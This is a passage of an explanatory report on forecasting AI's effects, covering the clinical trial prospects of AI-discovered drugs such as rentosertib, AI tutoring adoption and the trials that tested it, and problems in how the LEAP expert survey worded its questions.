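Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs and often kills. After safety tests in healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial in China with 71 patients. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that four roughly equal groups took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients could stay on their usual medicines.

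The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and side effects were about equally common in every group. The more promising result was on a secondary measure, forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. With about 18 patients in each group, a few unusual patients could account for much of the 119 mL difference. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that worsens over years.

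McTiernan reports that the Phase III trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for 52 weeks. Its main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, so this time success depends on whether the drug works.

### How often drugs fail, and how long trials take

Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase II is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients, and Phase III is meant to confirm the effect in many more patients. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) gives an average of 10.5 years from Phase I to approval for successful drugs. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development and reports that 7.9% of drugs entering Phase I are eventually approved. For cancer drugs, the chance is below 5%, according to *Big Data and Artificial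 Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

For all drugs, BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives success rates of 40% to 65% in Phase I and 29% in Phase II. Together with the overall 7.9%, these imply a rate for the rest of the process. Taking the middle of the Phase I range, the chance that a drug entering Phase III wins approval is

0.079 / (0.525 × 0.29) = 0.52.

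This is only a rough estimate. Other sources put the usual Phase II rate near 40%, which would lower the result to 38%.

| Stage | Success, all drugs | Success, AI-derived drugs | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 40–65% | 21 of 24 (88%) | 2 years |
| Phase II | 29–40% | 4 of 10 (40%) | 3½ years |
| Phase III and regulatory review | About 52% | Too few results | 5 years |
| Phase I to approval | 7.9% | About 18%, if the last stage is average | 10½ years |

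The durations are approximate shares of ITIF's average. The AI figures come from Jayatunga and colleagues, and *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* gives the sample sizes. With so few drugs, the 95% confidence intervals run from 68% to 97% for Phase I and from 12% to 74% for Phase II. AI-derived drugs therefore seem to do better than average in Phase I, but their Phase II rate could be far above or far below average.

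### Does faster discovery bring approval sooner?

Sceptics argue that AI shortens the search for a drug but not its trials. Exscientia and its partner finished the exploratory research for DSP-1181 in less than a year, compared with an industry average of about four and a half. Trials and review take another 10.5 years on average, so that saving would cut the total from 15 years to 11.5. Hassabis wants to reduce discovery to "weeks or months", but even if it took no time, a project that began at the end of 2026 would on average win approval in mid-2037.

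Rentosertib's history supports the sceptics. Insilico went from choosing the target to nominating a molecule in about 18 months. Getting from the start of Phase II, in July 2023, to the first Phase III dose took more than three years, although patients in the Phase IIa trial received the drug for only 12 weeks.

Tr\ials can sometimes be shortened, though. GB-0895 skipped Phase II, which would save about three and a half years, going by the durations in the table. Its developer could take that risk partly because another company had already shown that acting on the same target helps people with asthma, so it is unclear how much of the saving to credit to AI.

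A stronger reply is that better molecules fail less often. Of 100 drugs entering Phase I, about 8 would be approved at the table's usual success rates and 18 at its AI rates. But about 5 of the extra 10 approvals depend on a Phase II success rate of 40% rather than 29%, and the 40% is based on ten drugs. ProMarket reports that the Boston Consulting Group, which produced the AI figures, also assumed average success in Phase III and concluded that the overall gain was modest.

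AI may not account for all of the Phase I advantage either. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work with familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A fairer test would compare AI-derived drugs with ordinary drugs that act on equally familiar targets.

There is also reason to expect less improvement in Phase II. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI that designs excellent molecules for the wrong target will produce safe drugs that don't work. BenevolentAI's eczema drug met its safety goals in 91 adults but did not reduce itching or inflammation. Fortune (2025) reports that a trial of Recursion's drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain found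 that it was safe but produced little evidence that it worked, and Recursion later dropped it.

A drug that passes Phase I may not go on to a Phase II trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that DSP-1181's developers discontinued it after Phase I despite a favourable safety profile. The drug would have counted towards a Yes on a question about passing Phase I, even though it brought patients no closer to a new treatment.

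### From a drug's current phase to a date

The probability of approval by a deadline is the product of two probabilities:

P(approved by deadline) = P(ever approved) × P(in time | ever approved).

At the usual rates, a drug that enters Phase II at the end of 2026 has a 0.29 × 0.52 = 15% chance of ever winning approval. If it succeeds, the remaining stages take 8.5 years on average. Suppose actual times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, or 2.55 years. The end of 2035 is nine years after the drug enters Phase II, which is 0.2 standard deviations above the average, so about 58% of successful drugs would win approval by then. The drug's chance of approval by the end of 2035 is therefore 0.15 × 0.58 = 9%. Only about 4% of successful drugs would win approval by the end of 2030, so the chance by that date is 0.6%.

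The table repeats the calculation for each phase, with the result at AI success rates in brackets.

| Phase entered at the end of 2026 | Ever approved | Approved by end of 2030 | Approved by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 8% (18%) | 0.2% (0.4%) | 2.5% (6%) |
| Phase II | 15% (21%) | 0.6% (0.8%) | 9% (12%) |
| Phase III | 52% | 13% | 52% |

Better success rates matter more for a group of drugs than for any one of them. If ten independent candidates entered Phase II at the end of 2026, the chance of at least one approval by 2035 would be 60% at the usual rates and 72% at the AI rates. The chance of an approval by 2030 would be below 10% at either set of rates, because there isn't enough time.

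Rentosertib entered Phase III in September 2026, 4.3 years before the end of 2030. The same method gives a 32% chance that it will be approved by then if it succeeds, and an overall chance of 0.52 × 0.32 = 17%. The trial's design suggests a somewhat faster schedule than average. If recruitment takes 18 months, the last patient will finish treatment around March 2029. Six months to analyse the results and apply, and a year of review, would bring a decision in September 2030. This faster schedule justifies raising the 32% estimate, but only to 50%, because it leaves just three months for delays.

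But the drug's chance of success is probably below average, because the evidence that it works comes from a small, short trial and many earlier drugs for the disease have failed. Lowering that chance from 52% to 40% gives a forecast of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035 for approval by any national regulator, most likely China's. FDA approval would be less likely by either date, since the FDA might well require trials outside China.

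The same approach gives the chance that at least one AI-designed drug wins approval by the end of 2030. If AI must have chosen the target as well as designed the molecule, rentosertib is the leading candidate and the answer is about 20%. If designing the molecule is enough, GB-0895 also counts. It started Phase III in December 2025, so it has about a 50% chance of being in time and a 26% chance of approval, and the chance that at least one of the two succeeds is

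1 − (0.80 × 0.74) = 41%.

If physics-based design counts, zasocitinib alone has perhaps a 95% chance of producing a Yes, because it has already beaten an approved rival in Phase III. The chance that at least one of the three candidates succeeds is about 97%. Other candidates would add a little to the first two figures. A forecaster who doesn't know which definition will apply can't reasonably choose between 20% and 97%.

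## Schools and tutoring: forecasts without a regulator or billing record

A pupil can start using an AI tutor without a regulator's approval, a school's permission or a bill, so often nobody records when a product arrived or how many people use it. This makes forecasts about education harder to settle than forecasts about drugs or eye exams. But predictions about classroom technology are much older than AI, and several have reached their deadlines.

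### Predictions from Edison to Gates

In 1911 Thomas Edison, who was promoting a film projector, said that film would "largely supplement" print. Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) shows how his claim became stronger. In July 1913 he said that books "will soon be obsolete in the public schools" and that the school system would be "completely changed inside of ten years". In November 1922, eight months before that deadline, he still expected film to replace most textbooks "in a few years". By 1925 he admitted that film had mostly served entertainment, but he predicted that textbooks would cease to be the main medium of teaching within ten years. Schools were still teaching from textbooks in 1923 and 1935, so both ten-year forecasts failed. His 1911 forecast did much better because it only said that film would be used alongside books.

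Hack Education's *A Future With Only 10 Universities* (2013) quotes *Wired*'s 2012 account of two predictions by Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford AI researcher who founded the online course company Udacity. He predicted that in ten years job applicants would tout their Udacity degrees, and that in 50 years there would be "only 10 institutions in the world delivering higher education". Udacity later began selling short courses called "nanodegrees", so the first prediction could resolve either way, depending on whether a nanodegree counts as a degree.

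The second prediction isn't due until 2062, but a forecaster can check its progress before then. If the number of institutions fell at a steady rate from an estimated 17,000 to ten, about 14% would close or merge each year, and about 2,100 would remain in 2026. The United States alone still has more than 3,000.

Predictions about AI in schools are often vaguer. RAND's *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* cites a 2023–24 survey in which over 90% of school superintendents agreed that AI "will transform the way we educate students within five years". That wording is so loose that the superintendents will be able to say in 2029 that they were right almost whatever happens.

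Headlines can also change what a prediction claims. Vanguard's *In 10 years, AI will replace many doctors, teachers* (2025) attributes the claim in its title to Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. In the February 2025 television interview it quotes, he said great tutoring would become "free, commonplace" over the next decade. That prediction concerns what pupils can get, and it could come true by 2035 with as many teachers as today. In August 2026 he warned that AI "could also lead to many people learning less", as Walsh (2026) reports in *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education*. No outcome could refute that warning, because it says only that this is possible.

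### Testing what Gates said in 2023

Gates made a more testable prediction at an education conference in San Diego. The headline of NDTV's *Bill Gates Says AI Chatbots Will Teach Children To Read, Write* gives an 18-month deadline for chatbots to teach these skills. In the transcript, Gates said only that in the next 18 months AI would "come in as a teacher's aide and give feedback on writing", and would then improve what schools could do in maths. He also said AI would become "as good a tutor as any human ever could", but gave no date.

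A scorable version of Gates's forecast keeps the dated claim and sets aside the undated one. The Asia Business Daily's *Bill Gates* gives the date of the talk as 18 April 2023, so the deadline was 18 October 2024. Gates named neither a population nor a threshold, and AI could "come in" to a few classrooms or to most of them. Half of US public school teachers is a reasonable threshold for a technology that was supposed to become an ordinary aide. The forecast also needs a question about learning, since he also expected AI to bring a meaningful benefit in its first five years.

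| Adoption stage | Question, with a deadline of 18 October 2024 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: writing | Has a published comparison on at least 100 pupils' essays found AI feedback at least as good as feedback from trained people? | Probably no |
| Capability: maths | Does an AI model open to the public solve at least 80% of MATH, a standard set of competition problems for high-school pupils? | Yes |
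| Use | Do at least half of US public school teachers use AI every month to give feedback on writing? | No |
| Benefit | Has a randomised trial with at least 500 pupils found that they learn more when AI helps their teacher or tutor? | Yes |

In *Comparing the quality of human and ChatGPT feedback of students' writing*, Steiss, Tate and colleagues (2024) compared 200 pieces of feedback from trained people with 200 from ChatGPT on the same essays. The trained people did better on four of five measures, though ChatGPT wasn't far behind. The answer is only "probably no" because a lesser-known study may have found the opposite.

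Gates was right about maths, and for the right reason. In 2023 he explained that AI models spent the same amount of computation on every piece of text, however hard the problem, and he expected developers to fix this within about a year. On 12 September 2024, five weeks before the deadline, OpenAI released o1-preview, which works for longer on harder problems. It solved 85.5% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, compared with 60.3% for the company's previous model, GPT-4o.

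Surveys disagree about how many teachers used AI at all in 2024. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026) reports 32%, based on surveys by the EdWeek Research Center. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports 85% for the 2024–25 school year, based on a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology. The question about feedback has a clearer answer. When Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation asked teachers about nine tasks in spring 2025, the most common use of AI was preparing to teach, and only 37% of teachers used it for that at least monthly.

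The benefit question resolves Yes because of a US trial of an AI assistant for human tutors, whose results researchers posted 15 days before the deadline. If the question had required AI to teach pupils directly, the best evidence at the time would have been a Turkish trial that found no lasting gain.

Two of the four answers are therefore Yes. If Gates's "will" meant a probability between 80% and 95%, his average Brier score is between 0.34 and 0.45, worse than the 0.25 he would get by saying 50% every time. With so few questions, changing one threshold can reverse that result. If the writing question had asked only whether AI feedback was nearly as good as a trained person's, he would have scored between 0.19 and 0.23.

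### What schools don't record

In medicine, a forecaster can look up the day the FDA authorised an eye-screening product and count the claims under its billing code. Some US states approve textbooks and other teaching materials, but a teacher can use a general chatbot without that approval, and pupils' use of it produces no claims to count.

Schools often don't know which tools people use. On stage with Gates, Jessie Woolley-Wilson, then head of the maths software company DreamBox, said the average US school district had about 600 education technologies before the pandemic and over 1,400 after it. Pupils add tools of their own. According to *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026), half of US schools have no AI policy. Asking whether a school has "adopted" AI therefore misses much of what its pupils do and may count a licence that nobody uses.

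School marks are an unreliable substitute for regulatory or billing records, because pupils can use AI to do the work being marked. A forecasting question about learning has to rely on a test that pupils take without AI.

| Source | How often it appears | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Federal school surveys | The School Pulse Panel has run several times a year, and a larger teacher survey every two or three years | Tools that pupils use without the school knowing |
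| RAND panels of teachers and young people | Several times a year | How much people use AI, when the question asks only whether they do |
| Gallup surveys of teachers | About once a year | The same, and Gallup has recruited teachers from RAND's panel, so the two can share errors |
| Company usage figures | Whenever the company chooses | Who the users are and whether they learn anything |
| NAEP, the US national tests | Every two years for maths and reading in grades 4 and 8 | Why scores changed |
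| PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds | Every three years in most of its history, moving to every four after 2025 | Why scores changed, and every other age group |

Company figures can also make adoption sound wider than it is. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, reported that its AI tutor Khanmigo grew from 68,000 users in partner school districts in 2023–24 to more than 700,000 a year later. Even if all these users were pupils, they would make up only about 1.4% of US public school pupils.

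### How many teachers and pupils use AI in 2026

Teachers' use of AI has levelled off in the two survey series that are easiest to compare over time. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the share of teachers using AI in EdWeek's surveys was 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, and then held steady in 2026. Gallup's spring 2025 survey found that 60% of teachers used AI, with 32% of all teachers using it at least weekly and 28% less often. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 59% of educators used it in the 2025–26 school year.

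Other surveys report much higher use. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), which IBM paid for, found in July that 84% of educators had experience using AI tools. That wording could include somebody who tried a chatbot once at home, and the sample included administrators. Use also rose from 67% to 80% in the publisher HMH's own survey, so the plateau isn't certain. A question on whether "most teachers use AI" that doesn't name a survey would already resolve Yes, but one with a 70% threshold could resolve Yes or No.

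In a RAND survey described in eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026), the share of US middle school, high school and college students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December. Constantin reports from Stanford's AI Index that four in five students use AI for schoolwork. Diliberti (2026), in *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, found in November that use among teenagers was still rising fast and that richer parents encouraged it more. If richer parents' children also use better tools, a gap could be widening without showing in national averages.

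None of these surveys measures whether pupils are learning more. MeriTalk (2026) reports that 67% of students in the RAND survey of homework said that using AI more for schoolwork harms critical thinking. Students can't observe what they would have learned without AI, so their answers are a reason to run trials but can't replace them.

### What the trials found

| Trial | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
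| United States, AI advises human tutors | 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils | Pupils 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic |
| Turkey, ordinary chatbot | Nearly 1,000 high-school pupils across all groups | Exam marks 17% lower than the control group's, without AI |
| Turkey, chatbot that gives hints | The same trial | No clear difference in the exam |
| Nigeria, after-school lessons with a chatbot | Six weeks, teachers present | English scores 0.23 standard deviations higher |
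| Britain, supervised AI tutor | 165 secondary pupils | Pupils 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a first problem on the next topic than with a human tutor |

In the US trial, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested *Tutor CoPilot*, which suggests to a tutor what to say next in an online maths lesson. With the tool, pupils of the lowest-rated tutors were 9 percentage points more likely to show mastery in short checks at the end of lessons. These checks are much closer to what pupils had just practised than a state exam would be. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year.

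The Turkish trial shows why the choice of test matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some pupils a chatbot much like ChatGPT for maths practice, and gave others a version that offered teacher-written hints and held back the answer. Practice marks were 48% higher in the first group than among pupils without AI, and 127% higher in the second. When the researchers took the chatbots away, the first group did worse than pupils who had never had one, and the second group did about as well as those pupils. A forecast question that relied on practice marks would have resolved strongly in favour of both tools.

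Education Week (2026) reports that American teenagers also use AI to get direct answers to homework. They therefore probably use it more like the first Turkish group than like pupils in a carefully designed programme, which makes the 17% loss more relevant to national scores than a result from a single school would usually be.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) is a World Bank evaluation of the after-school programme in Nigeria. The gain in English would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile, a large improvement for six weeks. On a wider test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations. The comparison group received no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of additional time with a teacher, which may account for some of the gain.

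The British trial was small, and human tutors checked each of the AI's messages before pupils saw it. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the messages with little or no editing, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the education company Eedi. This supports a forecast that AI can tutor well under supervision, but the trial did not test the unsupervised tutoring that schools hoping to save on staff would want.

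Teachers who use AI may save time without helping pupils. Brenan reports that 64% of educators who use AI say it frees time for the parts of their job that matter most to them. However, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes one of the first randomised trials of AI in teaching, which found that AI can undermine learning. Students considered AI-assisted classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important.

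Gates himself gave a good reason to expect smaller gains outside trials. He said schools tend to choose talented teachers for a pilot and tell pupils that it matters, so results improve whatever the programme is. When other teachers get the same programme, results may not improve.

### Computers and the internet in schools

The share of American schools with a computer rose from 18% in 1981 to 98% in 1991, according to the historian Larry Cuban's *Computers Meet Classroom* (1993). The internet spread faster. Federal surveys found it in 35% of public schools in 1994 and 98% in 2000. The share of classrooms with a connection, a more demanding measure, rose from 3% to 77% over the same six years.

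Test scores barely changed when schools gained computers or internet access. *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools* (Goolsbee and Guryan, 2006) found that a federal subsidy connected many more Californian classrooms but had no measurable effect on achievement. *New Evidence on Classroom Computers and Pupil Learning* (Angrist and Lavy, 2002) found no gain from a large computer programme in Israel, and some evidence of lower maths scores in one grade. In a randomised study of more than 300 rural schools in Peru, providing about one laptop per pupil showed no effect on maths or reading after 15 months.

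In this reference class, most schools have the technology within six to ten years and average results don't change. AI spread even faster, reaching 60% of teachers less than three years after ChatGPT came out. Based on this history, we can be more confident about use than about learning. American mammography had the same gap between use and benefit. Gaines (2026), in *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet*, reports expectations that go well beyond this history, although AI's effect on test scores could be larger than the internet's and still be small.

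Software that adapts to each pupil has a better record than hardware. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) studied after-school centres in Delhi that combined such software with small-group teaching. The offer of a free place raised maths scores by 0.37 standard deviations in four and a half months. A forecaster who puts AI tutors in this narrower class should expect real gains, at least where someone makes sure pupils use them as intended.

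### Three questions for 2030

A three-person panel, like the earlier ones, settles disputes on all three questions.

> **Use.** Will at least half of US public school teachers use AI for their work every week in the 2029–30 school year? A kindergarten to grade 12 teacher counts as a user if they report using AI at least weekly, outside trials and pilots, for at least one of planning, making materials, teaching, marking or giving feedback. The answer will come from the first nationally representative survey by RAND or Gallup that asks about these uses, includes at least 1,000 teachers, covers that school year and has results published by 31 December 2030. A published share of 50% or higher means Yes. If there is no such survey, the organiser will commission one about the same school year, and the question is void if its results are not public by 30 June 2031.

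A reasonable starting probability is 70%. Weekly use was 32% in spring 2025, so it has to rise by 18 percentage points in five years. The plateau in 2026 calls for caution, but the EdWeek figure was also flat between 2023 and 2024, just before it nearly doubled. Suppliers are also adding AI to software that teachers already use. Opposition could slow adoption. Rubin reports in *Survey* that some parent groups have pushed for bans in New York City and Los Angeles, though 77% of parents in a national poll wanted schools to teach pupils to use AI. A ban on pupils' use might still leave teachers free to plan lessons with AI.

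> **Teaching staff.** Will US public schools employ at least 5% fewer teachers per 1,000 pupils in autumn 2030 than in autumn 2024? The organiser counts teachers in full-time equivalents and includes all pupils enrolled from pre-kindergarten to grade 12. The organiser calculates both ratios from the national totals in the federal Common Core of Data, using the latest figures public on 31 December 2032. If the federal government has not published totals for 2030 by then, the organiser uses state education departments' counts for the same states in both years, provided they cover at least 80% of pupils in 2024. If they cover less, the question is void.

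The chance is about 7%. Budget cuts after the 2008 financial crisis raised the number of pupils per teacher from 15.3 to 16.1 by 2013, or about 5% fewer teachers per pupil, but that fall took a severe recession. Pupil numbers are now declining, and schools usually cut staff more slowly than they lose pupils, which raises the number of teachers per pupil. However, pandemic aid to schools has ended, and some districts have to make cuts.

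Most of that 7% comes from budgets, not AI, so a Yes would be weak evidence that AI had replaced teachers. The question is more useful for testing bold predictions, because anyone who expects AI to replace many teachers by 2030 should give Yes a probability far above 7%.

> **Attainment.** Will the national average score in grade 8 mathematics on the 2030 NAEP be at least 279? The score is the whole-number average for public and private schools together, on the same 0-to-500 scale as the 2024 average of 274. The question resolves on the first official results published by 31 December 2031. If the government holds the test in 2031 instead of 2030, the 2031 results count, provided they appear by 31 December 2032. If there is no test in either year, or the new scores cannot be compared with those from 2024, the question is void.

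A starting probability of 10% seems about right. The average rose by 5 points between 2003 and 2009 and between 2005 and 2011, but no later six-year period has matched that. It dropped from 282 to 274 between 2019 and 2022 and had not recovered by 2024. It could recover somewhat without AI.

One standard deviation on this test is about 40 points. If half of pupils used an AI tutor that raised their scores by 0.1 standard deviations, the national average would rise by

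0.5 × 0.1 × 40 = 2 points.

To produce the full 5 points, the tutor would have to raise its users' scores by 0.25 standard deviations in ordinary schools across a whole country. That gain is slightly larger than the one in English in Nigeria. Meanwhile, pupils who let a chatbot do their homework would pull the average down.

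## Expert panels and automated question writing

Expert panels put the same question to hundreds of people so that a forecast doesn't depend on one person's opinion. Automated systems write thousands of questions and discard most of them, to avoid faults that a single writer may miss in their own questions.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same group of people about the future of AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the group, known as LEAP, after its first three surveys. It had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. It also had 60 "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 1,400 members of the public. None of the expert groups consists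 of doctors, teachers or people who run hospitals and schools, so the panel probably knows more about AI than about healthcare or education.

Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part, plus prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. When a question asks for a quantity, they usually give their median, 25th percentile and 75th percentile estimates. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave this group's answers less weight to correct for the imbalance, which hardly changed the results.

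One LEAP question asks what percentage of US working hours generative AI will assist at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. Its source is a survey-based study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the question gives two versions of the rule for replacing that study if it stops. In the headline, an expert panel that the institute appoints chooses a similar study, while in the detailed criteria the institute chooses one itself. If neither can find a suitable study, LEAP's members will settle the question by estimating the current figure.

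The experts' median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, a prediction-market page that copies the question. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a median of 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more.

The institute had told them that the share was 2.0% in September 2024 and described this figure as the average of the study's range. But the question gave that range as 1.3% to 5.4%, which averages 3.35%. The 2.0% came from an older version of the study. A newer version gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%, as the figure for November 2024.

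The forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 was therefore slightly below the 4.1% share a year earlier. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog shows the share rising steadily since then, so the forecast was almost certainly too low. It is less clear whether the experts underestimated AI or were misled by the wrong baseline. They had forecast a doubling from 2.0%, and a doubling from 4.1% would have given 8%. Their 18% forecast for 2030 is nine times the baseline they saw but only 4.4 times the corrected one. An expert who reached 18% by multiplying the baseline by nine would have forecast 37% if the institute had supplied the newer figure.

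The question is unlikely to need a substitute study soon, because Bick, Blandin and Deming now repeat their survey every quarter and post the results in a public tracker (*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, 2025). Workers report how many days they used AI in the previous week and roughly how long they actively used it on those days (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*). The tracker breaks down some results by industry and occupation, so an organiser could ask a similar question about hospital or school staff without starting a new survey.

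LEAP asked what percentage of weekly instructional hours US pupils would spend, on average, using AI tutoring or teaching tools. Murphy and colleagues left this question out of their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. The forecasters had no official figures to guide them, and the background information measured different things. For example, one survey found that 49% of US pupils used ChatGPT for schoolwork at least weekly, which is weak evidence of how many of their roughly 28 weekly hours of lessons involve AI.

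The question about drugs has a clearer definition, but forecasters may not have applied it. They were asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs will come from AI-discovered ones, and a drug counts only if its development depended on AI capabilities from after 2022. That would probably exclude rentosertib, which entered Phase II in July 2023. Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' forecasts into one distribution, with a median of 6% for 2030. That looks high, because trials take so long that very few drugs that meet the definition could be on sale by then.

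### Forecasts that depend on a condition

In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members to forecast health outcomes under different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. The table gives the experts' median forecasts from the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

| Outcome | Level in 2023 | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
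|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

With rapid progress, the experts expect US life expectancy to rise by about 16 years in the 77 years after 2023, only about 3 years more than it rose in the 77 years before. With slow progress, they expect less than half the past gain. Many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered with AI would soon do much to reduce deaths from the three diseases, because they blamed those deaths on poverty and weak health systems. Several thought AI could reduce deaths by reducing poverty.

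A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs. If AI progress is slow, nobody will observe how many people would have died in 2050 after rapid progress, so the forecast for rapid progress is void. At most one column of the table can be scored, and neither will be if progress falls between the two. The difference between the columns, 1.15 million deaths a year, can never be scored, although it matters most to anyone deciding how much to invest in AI for health.

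Cancelling a forecast in this way keeps the scoring rule proper. If the condition has a probability of *c*, then

expected score = *c* × (expected score if the condition occurs),

and a forecaster who can't influence *c* still does best by being honest. However, the reward for effort shrinks with *c*. If the condition has a 10% chance, research that would improve a Brier score by 0.05 on an ordinary question improves the expected score by only 0.005. Forecasters therefore have little reason to work hard on the unlikely scenarios, which may be the ones that planners know least about.

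The difference between the columns also isn't a forecast of AI's effect, because a world in which AI advances rapidly may be richer or better governed for other reasons, and greater wealth or better government could also reduce deaths.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

No statistical office measures whether AI progress is slow or rapid, so LEAP made its own members the judges in its first survey. Forecasters predicted what percentage of the panel would vote at the end of 2030 for "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress. Prelec proposed a similar approach for questions about Russian aggression.

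The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%. In its first report, the institute said that the average expert "thinks there is a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario, but it had not asked the experts for that probability. Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). The pseudonymous blogger titotal then showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the report had mixed up three questions to which the same belief leads to different answers.

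In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster also thinks that the panel will choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress really is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%.

The survey instead asked what share of the members would choose "rapid". If about 86% would choose it when the rapid scenario occurs and about 20% otherwise, the best answer depends on the scoring rule.

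| Question | Best answer |
|---|---|
| What is the chance that progress will be rapid? | 23% |
| What is the chance that the panel will choose "rapid"? | 36% |
| What share of members will choose "rapid", scored by squared error? | 35% |
| What share of members will choose "rapid", scored by absolute error? | 20% |

LEAP uses squared error, so this forecaster should have answered 35%. Under the same assumptions, someone who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress has only about a 5% chance. Other respondents probably answered the simpler question and meant exactly 23%. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading the question this way. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. The published average therefore mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can separate them now.

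The institute corrected its wording in several places, and the revised report says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP's members will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended the question because it can be scored and because a stubborn forecaster may still usefully predict what others will say. He also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the error did not overturn the report, but wanted the institute to ask for the plain probability as well. Asking both seems right, since the plain question shows what experts believe and the panel question can test their accuracy.

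Bouchard had another objection, which the correction doesn't address. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, so someone who expected less still had to choose "slow". If the 2026 survey used the same scenario, its health forecasts for "slow" progress assume fairly capable AI.

A later LEAP question avoids part of the confusion by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree that a defined event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at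 no more than five times the cost of human labour. The outcome is yes or no, so forecasts can be given a Brier score, but they still combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

Even a well-reported number can mislead if the forecasters' reasons are left out. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. The institute's blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group". Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many superforecasters had said an early win would not mean much, partly because the test has many questions about weather, sports and financial data. The full report included this caveat, but the blog post did not. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an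 interest in making this objection, but its quotations from the report support the objection.

### "Adoption" without a definition

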